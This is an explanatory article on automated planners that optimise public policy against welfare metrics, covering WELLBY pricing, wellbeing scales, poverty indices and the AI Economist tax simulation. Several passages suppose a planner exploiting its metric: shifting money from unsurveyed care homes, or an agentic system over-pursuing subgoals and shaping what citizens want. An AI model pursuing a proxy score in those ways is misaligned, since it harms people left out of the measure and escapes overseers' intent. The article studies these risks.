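# Optimising public policy against welfare metrics with automated planners

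## What an automated welfare planner is

An automated planner is a computer system that chooses or proposes policies by searching for those that score best on a stated objective. An automated welfare planner is one whose objective measures how well people's lives go, such as average life satisfaction or the share of households that cannot heat their homes. Economists have long reasoned about an imaginary planner of this kind, and statistical offices now collect many of the numbers it would need. Software that can do the searching is recent. Researchers have built such planners in simulation, while the AI systems that governments used in late 2026 mostly did more routine tasks.

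### Once round the loop

Suppose a regional government wants its two million adults to lead better lives, and instructs a planner to raise their average life satisfaction. The officials are assuming that a good life is one that satisfies the person living it, which philosophers dispute. If that assumption is wrong, the planner can carry out every later step perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

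The idea of welfare needs a metric, a number that a fixed procedure produces to represent it. Suppose a survey team asks 1,000 residents each year to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the mean is 7.2. This figure is subject to measurement error because some people do not answer, and two equally contented people may use the scale differently. The mean also varies by chance. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the change in the mean from one year to the next has a standard error of about 0.09, so a real gain of 0.1 would be hard to tell from chance.

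The metric becomes a target when the government tells the planner to reach 7.3 within three years. It is then subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. An average also doesn't show who gains. It rises by 0.1 whether everybody gains 0.1 or half the population gains 0.4 and the other half loses 0.2.

Nobody has tried most of the policies available, so the planner needs a model of society to predict how each would affect the score. The model may treat a correlation as a cause. For example, people who live near parks may be more satisfied because satisfied people can afford to live there. Searching makes such errors worse, because the policy with the highest predicted score out of ten thousand is quite likely to be one whose effect the model overestimates.

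The household survey reaches members of leisure centres but never care home residents, so the planner might move money from care homes to leisure centres. It could do this without malfunctioning. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that a system learning by trial and error gives no weight to anything outside its objective unless someone adds an explicit constraint.

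People then respond in ways the model did not always predict, such as moving house, changing jobs or finding out what the survey is for. A local official whose budget depends on the score might schedule the interviews for the week after a festival. This is called gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to track.

Finally, the team measures again, the planner updates its model, and the loop restarts. The new figure may arrive too late to help, or nobody may be able to tell which policy caused it. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British case that did not involve AI. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice gave the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies on payment-by-results contracts. Reoffending figures took two years to come in, and officials could not attribute them to any one company. A faster optimiser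 working from the same data would have had to wait just as long. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, so two reasonable measures of the same problem moved in opposite directions. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

### Welfare, wellbeing and need

Welfare and wellbeing both mean how well people's lives go, though economists usually use "welfare" more narrowly, to mean the extent to which people's preferences are satisfied. Subjective wellbeing is how people feel and how they rate their own lives. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have commonly sorted theories of wellbeing into three families.

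Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant to live. This view easily explains why pain is bad for anyone who feels it. Robert Nozick challenged it in 1974 with the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them.

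On the preference account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This allows for people wanting very different things. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) write with some irony, in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, that the account also attracts economists because they presume it spares them any judgement about what is worth wanting. Money then serves as the measure, since people with more of it can satisfy more of their preferences. But people want some things out of ignorance, and other things that make no difference to their own lives.

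The remaining family of theories holds that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed a related approach based on capabilities, the things people are really able to do and be. It distinguishes someone who fasts from someone who starves, although both go without food. One difficulty with using a list is that whoever writes it decides what counts as good for other people.

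A planner's choices would depend on which account of welfare its metric followed. For example, a scheme might offer cheap mortgages on large houses an hour's drive from work. The buyers would get what they wanted, which a desire theorist would count as a gain, but their mornings would become more unpleasant, which a hedonist would count as a loss. A list theorist would ask how the driving affected their health and their time with their children. The life-satisfaction question does not fit neatly into any of these accounts, because respondents may have moods, fulfilled wishes or achievements in mind when they answer it.

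A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it. A man with untreated diabetes may need insulin that he refuses and want a motorcycle that he does not need. If he needs a certain drug, he needs it under any name, because the need depends on his body, but he can want the branded pill and turn down an identical generic one, because wanting depends on how he thinks of it. Needs also have a limit in a way that wants do not, since insulin beyond the right dose does him no good.

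If a planner weighs preferences by what people would pay, many mild preferences among well-off people can outweigh one pensioner's need for heating. A planner that prioritised needs would first ensure that the pensioner had some minimum level of warmth. The drawback is that an official must decide where serious harm begins and will sometimes have to overrule the person concerned.

### Automating a decision and optimising a policy

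Much government software is not a welfare planner, because it only applies rules. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish automating a task from optimising a policy. A tax office automates a task when its software carries out a policy that people have already settled, for instance by calculating a tax bill. In optimisation, people state the outcome they want and the system searches for a policy to achieve it. Most public debate has been about automated decisions that go wrong, but Mökander and Schroeder argue that optimisation creates tensions even when the system does what its designers intended.

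In one thought experiment, an AI system continually revises a country's taxes to reduce economic inequality. Policymakers would first write the goal function, the formula the system tries to maximise, perhaps using standard inequality measures such as the Gini index. They would also decide what the system could change (what to tax, at what rates, with which exemptions and credits) and what data it could see, which would have to include detailed records of how individuals react to particular taxes. The system would then try out variations on the real population, observe the results and adjust.

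Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend the scheme, and they note that even Sweden lacks the data infrastructure for it. They do see one benefit for democracy, which is that somebody must write down what a policy is for before an optimiser can run, and citizens can then dispute it. So far, work of this kind has stayed in simulations such as the AI Economist, in which a learning algorithm sets taxes for simulated workers.

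In the tax example, people set the target and the system pursues it. A planner might also choose the target or propose changing it. If a minister asks only for "better wellbeing", the system has to choose a metric. Or, after several turns of the loop, it might propose replacing average life satisfaction with the share of people who rate their lives below 5. That could well be an improvement, but the officials who review the proposal must then judge the metric as well as the policies. They can't use the old metric to decide whether the new one is better, because the old metric is what is in dispute.

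The line between setting a target and pursuing it is blurred. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a division of labour in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries, and an agentic system, one that carries out long tasks with little supervision, plans the steps. But planning steps means setting smaller targets. A system told to raise life satisfaction might aim to cut waiting times for anxiety treatment, and go on cutting them after this has stopped doing anyone much good. Mökander and Schroeder add a deeper worry, that a system which shapes what citizens want is in effect shaping the ends of policy, whoever wrote the goal function. A satisfaction target is open to this problem because satisfaction can rise when people come to expect less, as well as when their circumstances improve.

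### Where the idea comes from

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1789 that legislators judge laws by the pleasure and pain they cause. He listed factors to consider, including how intense a pleasure is, how long it lasts and how many people share it, but he had no data with which to calculate the total.

Twentieth-century economists mostly replaced pleasures with preferences and imagined a "benevolent social planner" who maximises total utility according to a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one number. Fabian and colleagues explain that the cost–benefit analysis used by finance ministries is the practical descendant of this idea. Textbooks recommend ranking every potential policy by its cost–benefit ratio and funding from the top of the list until the money runs out.

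Measured happiness entered the story in the 1990s, when psychologists and economists began to present wellbeing as a field of research, and its advocates soon wanted governments to aim at it. In Britain the early ambitions mostly came to nothing. The coalition government that took office in 2010 had more lasting effects, among them the national wellbeing statistics, and by 2021 the Treasury had published a formula for putting a money value on WELLBYs. (A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one person for one year.)

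The economist Paul Frijters and his co-authors had gone further in 2020. They wanted the civil service to adopt life satisfaction as its metric until a better one was found, to keep an up-to-date list of each policy's effect on it, and to rank all possible policies by the extra happiness they yield per pound. This is already a planning algorithm, carried out by analysts instead of software. Fabian and colleagues complain that it leaves citizens almost no role beyond voting.

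### What governments were doing in late 2026

The best international figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to its *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 31 of 36 member countries used AI in internal processes, but only 13 used it to support policymaking. The survey covers 2023 and 2024 and leaves out the United States and Germany, so it probably understates current use. Some of the uses counted are only loosely policymaking. The OECD's example is Parlex, a British tool that finds what members of parliament have said on a subject. An earlier OECD review of 200 government projects, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, also found few in policy evaluation, which is how governments learn whether a policy worked.

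More recent news fits this picture. In November 2026 Irish officials told ministers that their public service used AI mainly to draft, summarise and process documents (The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026). Japan opened an AI pilot to about 180,000 government employees that will help them draft answers to parliamentary questions, while human staff keep the policy judgements (The Straits Times, *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*, 2026). The British government says that its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking them (Stokel-Walker, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2026). GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes how officials test draft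 announcements on AI personas to see how citizens might misread them. These personas are a rudimentary model of society, but officials use them to improve the message rather than the policy.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards an AI adviser at the centre of government. In September 2026 it launched a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised assistants, which assess the impact of proposed policies against national priorities, recommend a course to ministers and monitor the results, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The Cabinet also approved a procedure for issuing decisions with the system's support, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). In *Emirati experts* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, Mohammed Alketbi, an Emirati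 specialist in agentic AI, expects the next phase to run from analysis through action to monitoring and adaptation, with ministers still accountable. That would be most of the loop, but "national priorities" is a much looser standard than a welfare score. The numerical targets in the country's agentic AI strategy, which the Cabinet approved in November, concern how the government itself works. They include cutting the time it takes to develop strategies by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Time is easy to measure, but it is less clear what a 90% improvement in quality would consist of.

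Ukraine has come closer to optimisation, though only in discussion. Its digital ministry is testing a system that reports who would benefit from a government decree and whether the effect on citizens and businesses is positive, neutral or negative. 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A Future Without Errors") also raises the idea of asking an AI for a state budget that delivers 2% growth, preserves military spending and allows for higher pay for soldiers. That request has the form of a planner's problem, a target with constraints, but the target is growth rather than welfare, and the ministry insists that a human makes the final decision.

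Showing the whole loop in ordinary local government requires a hypothetical example. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) describes an imagined county where AI compares housing needs with flood risk and transport, ranks sites for low-income homes, and presents the ranking to policymakers and residents. The residents reply that the estimate of need has missed the county's many domestic workers, and the system revises its list. The people affected correct the measure before anyone uses it to decide where to build, a chance nobody had under the probation contracts.

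In June 2026 Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) proposed making public happiness an objective of AI policy. They argued that the European Union should demand more in return for the tax breaks, land, electricity and looser rules that AI companies receive. A company seeking such support would have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and policymakers would hold it accountable for the prediction. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted their paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies*, in August. It concentrates on three determinants of happiness from psychology: relatedness (bonds with other people and with nature), competence and autonomy. In the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, the researchers warn that chatbots that mimic empathy can crowd out human company, and that reliance on generative AI can erode skills. The researchers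 treat the three determinants as causes of happiness, whereas a list theorist would count them as parts of a good life in their own right and would want them protected even where the happiness score did not change.

The proposal would tie public money to a happiness metric, though it does not call for an automated planner. Each company would write the forecast that officials later judge it by, which would give it a strong incentive to forecast whatever is easiest to show.

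## How welfare, wellbeing and need are turned into numbers

A company that had to forecast its effect on public happiness would need a unit to measure it. To make one, someone usually decides what a good life is, then writes a question or picks some indicators, sets a scale, weights the parts if there are several, and adds up the results across people. Every step involves a value judgement, although the later ones look more like arithmetic.

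### Choosing what to ask

Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked four questions about personal wellbeing since 2011. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, to what extent they feel the things they do are worthwhile, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. A hedonist would look mainly at yesterday's happiness and anxiety, whereas someone who thinks a good life needs a purpose would care more about the "worthwhile" question.

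HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) relies mostly on the satisfaction question, partly because the answer combines people's feelings with a judgement of how their lives measure up to their hopes. The question has also been used in so many studies that analysts can easily compare results, which is a sensible reason to choose it but has nothing to do with what makes a life good. The guidance gives no standard money value for changes in the other three answers, so a scheme that made people's work feel more worthwhile but left their satisfaction unchanged would add nothing to the total in pounds. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's discussion paper *Measurement really matters* argues that subjective wellbeing has several dimensions and that one question can't measure it well.

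A government can also measure welfare without asking people how they feel, by counting things such as years of schooling or access to clean water. This avoids relying on people's moods on the day of a survey, but the government must then trust whoever chooses what to count. Barrington-Leigh (2021), in *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, prefers asking people. He concedes that they are poor judges of how a hypothetical change would affect them, but thinks only they can say how good their present circumstances feel.

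### Whether the points are the same size

Averaging the answers assumes that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8, and that one point means the same amount of wellbeing for everybody. The Treasury's guidance states both assumptions, and economists have argued about them for years.

The numbers assigned to survey answers can determine which of two towns ranks as happier. Suppose a survey allows three answers, "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Everyone in one town picks the middle answer, while a second town splits evenly between the top and the bottom. If analysts code the answers as 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. If they use 1, 2 and 4, the divided town averages 2.5 and ranks as happier. If they use 0, 2 and 3, it averages 1.5 and ranks as less happy. Each coding keeps the answers in the right order, so the answers alone can't show which is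 correct.

The usual statistical remedies assume that happiness follows some known curve beneath the survey answers. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) proved that these remedies do not help much. Unless happiness has exactly the same spread in both groups, an analyst can stretch the scale to reverse which group has the higher average. Bond and Lang also checked nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data did not meet the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

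Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, answered sceptics with evidence that people's ratings of their feelings predict their behaviour. They used surveys that followed roughly 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia over many years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year, and the surveys recorded whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the next. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to do these things, and the relationship was roughly linear. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted behaviour better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status, though often narrowly. For separations in Britain, for example, the rating explained 19.2% of the variation and the other variables explained 18.0%.

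This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that the points on the scale are equally spaced. A linear relationship between ratings and exits shows equal spacing only if the chance of leaving changes linearly with the feeling itself. The main estimates also compare each person with their own past, so they can't show that two people who both answer 6 feel the same.

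In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) examined how much it would matter if the gaps between points on a wellbeing scale were unequal. They scored each possible scale from 0, where all the gaps are equal, to 1, where a single gap accounts for the entire range. In their experiments, most people used scales in a nearly linear way. They then reproduced the results of 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals, comprising about 28,000 estimates. Plausibly unequal gaps could reverse the direction of about 25% of the results, and with no limit on how unequal the gaps could be, the figure rose to about 60%. Very precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to be reversed.

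The relative sizes of effects were much less certain than their directions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* gives an example from American data in which the income equivalent of a single change in circumstances ranges from about $186,000 to $312,000 a year under plausible stretching of the scale. This is a serious problem for an automated planner, because to choose between a job scheme and a tax cut it needs an estimate of how bad unemployment is compared with a loss of income.

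People may also place the same situation at different points on a scale. To test this, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. The workers' ratings differed substantially, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that differences in how respondents space the points had little to do with who they were. The findings are compatible, because two people can space their points identically while one of them answers a point higher throughout.

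Some respondents use only a few prominent values on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that less educated people were more likely to do this, and that it had led researchers to underestimate how much income adds to life satisfaction. This error affects one way of setting the price of a WELLBY, which divides income by its estimated effect.

### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

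HM Treasury recommends valuing one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The £13,000 figure is the midpoint between the results of two quite different calculations.

The lower estimate starts from the money value that British officials already use in health policy for a QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life in full health. In 2019 prices it was £70,158. The analysts needed to know how many points of life satisfaction a QALY was worth. They set the top of the range at 8, about the average for people with no health problems. The bottom had to be the point at which a life is no better than death. Respondents in one small British study put it at around 2, but the analysts thought this too high, partly because far fewer people kill themselves than report satisfaction of 2 or less, so they assumed 1. A QALY is then worth seven points, and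 £70,158 divided by 7 is £10,023 per point. Using 2 would have given about £11,700.

The higher figure comes from the effect of income. In the study the analysts used, life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income added the same amount. The coefficient was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they multiplied it by 11/7 to convert it to the 11-point scale, which gave 1.96. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 gives £15,649 per point, the rate at which a person on average earnings could trade income for satisfaction. The analysts could instead have matched the two scales end to end by multiplying by 10/6, which would have given about £14,700.

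By the same reasoning, one point would be worth about £30,600 to somebody earning £60,000 and £7,700 to somebody earning £15,000. The Treasury rejects this as inequitable and uses the same value for everyone. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the method also had to be easy to adopt and consistent with both the evidence and existing government values.

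If a trial raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit at £13,000 per point per year is £2,600 per person in each year. Unemployment lowers satisfaction by about 0.46 points, a loss worth £5,980 a year on top of the lost wages.

This simplicity is a drawback when the changes are large. Extra money benefits people less as they get richer, so compensating someone for a big loss takes disproportionately more of it. On the income method, compensating a person earning £30,673 for the loss of a full point would take about £20,400, well above £15,649. The guidance therefore suggests a second calculation when a change exceeds about half a point. Its example is a study of homes flooded by sewage, done for the water company Anglian Water. The standard WELLBY price puts the harm at £145,220 per property, and the second calculation puts it at £180,501. A survey that asked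 customers to value a reduced risk of flooding produced a figure of £101,500. Those customers were imagining a flood, whereas the wellbeing figures came from people who had experienced one.

The £13,000 was still the basis of the official value in 2026. Analysts update it for inflation and growth in income per head, and the LSE's Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) puts the result at £15,920 in 2024 prices. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its general manual for appraising public spending, still refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for the current value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June whether she planned to update that guidance. Reeves pointed to the 2021 guidance and the new *Green Book*, and announced no change.

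### Weighting the parts

When a survey measures wellbeing with a single question, respondents weigh the different parts of their lives themselves. Someone who answers 7 might have balanced a good marriage against a bad back. This spares officials from having to decide how much each is worth.

People may weight things differently when they report their wellbeing than when they make choices. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave people hypothetical choices and also asked which option would make them more satisfied or happier. As Kimball recounts in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, people were more likely to choose the higher-income option than to think it would improve their satisfaction or happiness. A government that maximised life satisfaction would therefore give income less weight than its citizens do when they choose.

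The study compared people's choices with their own predictions of satisfaction, so its result can't be explained by the common reply from defenders of satisfaction measures that people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. Some people chose the better-paid option even though they expected it to leave them no more satisfied. They may have wanted the money for their children, or for something else that a question about their own satisfaction doesn't measure. Hedonists can still say that these people chose badly, which the preference account of welfare rules out. The experiment shows that measures based on choice and on satisfaction can give different results, but it doesn't settle which one a government should follow.

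Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and their co-author Kristen Cooper want governments to collect satisfaction data, but don't think the data are ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. They favour combining several questions into an index, weighted by the trade-offs people say they would make. They acknowledge that this approach has its own theoretical and practical problems.

Many existing indices set their weights more crudely. The United Nations' Human Development Index treats health, education and income as equally important. Barrington-Leigh objects that nothing supports such weights except the decision to use them, and that they don't hold up once the public starts paying attention to the index. He also cites an index of progress on the Sustainable Development Goals that adds up 100 numbers and counts them all equally. Equal weights can still favour some topics over others,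 depending on how somebody drew up the list. Splitting one indicator for water into two, for instance, would double the weight on water.

Barrington-Leigh proposes taking the index's weights from life satisfaction data. Statisticians would estimate how strongly each objective condition, such as employment or trust in neighbours, affects satisfaction, and use these estimates as the weights. Anybody could check these weights, and statisticians could revise them as evidence improved. But the weights would be relative effect sizes, which Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be very sensitive to the spacing of the scale. They would also reflect only what matters to the people who answer the survey. Researchers have found that countries' scores for climate action tend to fall as wellbeing rises, so weights based on satisfaction could count climate action as a harm. Barrington-Leigh deals with this by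 keeping the environment out of the index. Independent agencies would set limits on the use of resources, and governments would pursue satisfaction within those limits.

### Counting deprivations

Poverty measures usually start from a list of things that nobody should lack. The best-known method of combining them, from the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, uses two cut-offs. The first defines what counts as deprived on each indicator, and the second sets how much total deprivation makes a household poor.

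This example has four households and four indicators. Malnutrition and having a child out of school each have a weight of 1/3, while lack of clean water and lack of electricity each have a weight of 1/6. A household is poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least 1/3.

| Household | Deprivations | Weighted total | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | No |
| 2 | Electricity | 1/6 | No |
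| 3 | School, water | 1/2 | Yes |
| 4 | Malnutrition, school, electricity | 5/6 | Yes |

Half of the households are poor, so the headcount, H, is 1/2. The intensity, A, is the average total among the poor, which is 2/3. The final measure is H × A, or 1/3. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research centre publish, uses this method with ten indicators and the same cut-off of one third.

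Multiplying the headcount by intensity gives a government some credit for helping very poor people who remain poor, which a plain headcount does not. If household 4 gets electricity, it is still poor, so the headcount doesn't change, but intensity falls and the measure drops from 0.33 to 0.29.

However, the poverty cut-off can lead a planner to favour a less deprived household. Suppose there is one free school place, and either household 3 or household 4 could take it. Giving it to household 4 would lower the measure by 0.08. Giving it to household 3, which is less deprived, would lower the measure by 0.125, because that household would no longer count as poor and its lack of clean water would also drop out of the calculation. A planner minimising the measure would therefore choose household 3. Nobody intended this effect, and the cut-off seems reasonable when the measure is only used to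 describe poverty.

### Predicting need from a roof and a fridge

A welfare agency has to decide which households to help, but it often can't observe their incomes. Where most people work informally, there are few payslips to check. Governments in many poorer countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, have therefore used a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from things a visitor can see.

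Statisticians first survey a few thousand households in detail and add up everything they consume. They then use regression, a statistical method, to find the formula that best predicts consumption from features such as floor material, the number of people and the appliances. Officials record the same features for every applicant, apply the formula, and help those whose predicted consumption falls below a cutoff.

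Suppose the formula for the logarithm of monthly consumption per person, in dollars, starts at 4.70, adds 0.20 for a concrete floor and 0.25 for a fridge, and subtracts 0.10 for each member of the household. A family of five with a concrete floor and a fridge scores 4.65, which corresponds to about $105 a month. If the eligibility line is $100, the family gets nothing. An otherwise identical family without a fridge scores 4.40, or about $81, and qualifies.

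Suppose the first family's main earner lost her job last month and the family is living on $70 a head. It still has the fridge, so its score has not changed. Families build up assets over years but can fall into need within a week, so a proxy means test is better at finding long-term poverty than sudden hardship. It also tends to overestimate the consumption of the very poorest, because regression predictions cluster closer to the average than the real values do. Raising the line would bring in more of these families but also more who don't need the help, so whoever sets it must decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid the other.

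Even when the formula predicts consumption correctly, consumption is only a proxy for need. A disabled man may have to spend far more than his neighbour to avoid the same harm, and if he does, he will look better off. Households that learn the formula can also hide assets it counts, such as a fridge, to appear poorer.

### Adding people together

Planners must decide whose scores to include before adding them up. Britain's main wellbeing statistics leave out children, so an automated planner using them would value a playground only for its effect on adults. *The C-WELLBY* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on how to value children's wellbeing in cost–benefit analysis. It finds that children aged 10 and over give fairly stable answers to the satisfaction question, and recommends using the ordinary WELLBY for them.

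The formula that combines the scores is the social welfare function. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for each person's wellbeing. The utilitarian version is the plain sum:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes WELLBYs in these terms, with every person and every point on the scale counting equally. Prioritarians think that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They put each score through a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, before adding:

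W = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ

A threshold count measures only how many people have a welfare level, w, below a minimum, z. The aim is to make that number as small as possible.

Suppose three people score 3, 7 and 8, and a government can afford only one of two policies. Policy A helps the two who are already doing well, while Policy B helps only the person who scores 3.

| | Scores | Sum | Sum of square roots | People below 5 |
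|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3, 7, 8 | 18 | 7.21 | 1 |
| Policy A | 3, 8, 9.5 | 20.5 | 7.64 | 1 |
| Policy B | 5, 7, 8 | 20 | 7.71 | 0 |

A ranks higher on the plain sum, with £32,500 of benefit in a year at £13,000 a point, against £26,000 for B. B ranks higher on the other two formulas. All three formulas use the same data, so better measurement would not settle the choice between A and B.

Each formula has a drawback. Under the sum, taking a point from the person at 3 to give slightly more than a point to the person at 8 counts as an improvement. The prioritarian formula avoids this, but somebody has to decide how much extra weight the worst off should get, and there is no obvious reason to use a square root. The threshold count is the easiest to explain to the public but the most erratic. Raising the person at 3 to 4.9 would count for nothing, while raising someone from 4.9 to 5 would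 count as a complete success. The exact wording of the threshold also matters, since A and B would have tied if the government had counted people at 5 or below.

The ranking also depends on the dispute about scales. A raises scores by 2.5 points near the top and B by 2 points lower down, so B would beat A even on a plain sum of true wellbeing if the lower points were just over a quarter larger than the upper ones. This would require a scale only about 3% non-linear on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, well within the range they consider plausible. The square roots could therefore express either a moral view, that the worst off deserve priority, or a factual one, that a step near the bottom of the scale is bigger than a step near the top, and the formula alone doesn't show which its designer had in mind.

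One way to avoid this problem is to use the median, the score of the person in the middle, because stretching the scale never changes which median is higher. Here the median is 8 under A and 7 under B. But the median would be the same whether the first person scored 3 or 0, so it is a poor guide for a government that cares about the people with the lowest scores.

The *Green Book* lets analysts favour poorer people by multiplying a group's monetary gains by a welfare weight. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, with the result raised to the power of 1.3. For a group on half the national median, the weight is about 2.46, so a £100 gain counts as about £246. A utilitarian could accept this weighting, although it looks prioritarian, because the stated reason for it is that an extra pound benefits a poorer person more.

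Johanna Thoma, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, argues that weights of any kind address only part of what people mean by fairness. Weights affect how the chosen metric is distributed, but some people care more about the distribution of resources or opportunities. Risk raises a separate problem. In one of her examples, a policy could expose ten million people to an extra 0.002% risk each of losing 30 WELLBYs, or expose a thousand people to an extra 10% risk each of the same loss. The first option has an expected loss of 6,000 WELLBYs and the second 3,000, yet many people would find the first fairer because it does not concentrate the risk on a few people. A formula can reflect that view or not, depending on whether its designer applied the weights to each person's prospects beforehand or to the outcomes afterwards. Thoma concludes that officials should see several metrics,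 because using only one makes its author's answers to such questions look like scientific findings.

British practice is closer to her position than one would expect from the WELLBY's single price. The *Green Book* tells officials not to judge value for money by one summary figure alone, or to use such figures to compare proposals with different objectives. That rules out the ranking of every possible policy by happiness per pound that Frijters and his co-authors wanted. It also leaves the final trade-offs to a minister, whose judgement a planner can't use until somebody writes it down as a formula.

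## How an automated planner finds a policy

Once somebody has written the formula, the planner has to find a policy that scores well on it. It can't try thousands of tax systems on a real country, so researchers have trained planners on simulated people. The main difficulty is that people change what they do when the policy changes, so a tax that would have raised a great deal of money from last year's incomes may raise much less.

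### Learning taxes by trial and error

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by having the people and the planner learn together. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more.

The simulated economy is a grid on which four or ten workers walk around, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on a skill that differs between workers and never changes. Every action takes effort, and building a house takes ten times as much as walking one step. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each.

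Each worker learns to maximise its own utility:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins after tax and L is the total effort spent so far. The constant η, which the researchers set at 0.23, makes extra coins count for less as a worker gets richer. An extra 100 coins adds about 32 to the utility of a worker who has 100 and about 20 to that of a worker who has 1,000.

At the start of each tax year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see incomes, trades and prices, but not skills. Zheng and colleagues tried two social welfare functions. One is a weighted sum of utilities:

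W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ωₙuₙ

Each weight ω is proportional to 1/C, so the utility of a worker with 50 coins counts ten times as much as that of a worker with 500. The other function is a product:

W = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index and runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when all workers have the same number. An economy with 1,000 coins and an equality of 0.5 scores 500, while one with 800 coins and an equality of 0.65 scores 520. The planner would therefore give up a fifth of the coins for that gain in equality.

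Workers and planner learn by the same rule. Each maximises the expected value of

r₁γ + r₂γ² + r₃γ³ + …

where r is the change in its own score (u for a worker, W for the planner) at each step, and γ is 0.998, which makes later changes count slightly less.

Learning at both levels at once is unstable, because a change in taxes alters which behaviour benefits the workers most, and their new behaviour then alters which taxes work best. If the planner began with very high rates, the workers might learn that effort never benefits them and stop doing anything. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, and raised the penalty for effort gradually. They then introduced taxes at random rates, with a low ceiling at first, so that the workers learned to respond to many different systems. After that, the planner began to settle on the rates that had raised welfare. The two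 levels kept adapting to each other over a billion steps.

### What the planner and the workers learned

The researchers compared the result with the Saez tax, which comes from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The formula gives the best marginal tax rate τ at each income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society gives to people who earn more than z, a describes how quickly incomes thin out above z, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If G is 0.4, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best rate is 37.5%. If people respond half as strongly, the best rate rises to about 55%.

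In a very simple economy where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula gives, which shows that the method can find a known right answer. In the full economy, the planner did better than the formula. With four workers, it raised the weighted sum of utilities by over 8% and the product of equality and productivity by over 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Two population sizes are too few to show a trend, but they give no reason to expect larger gains in a country of millions.

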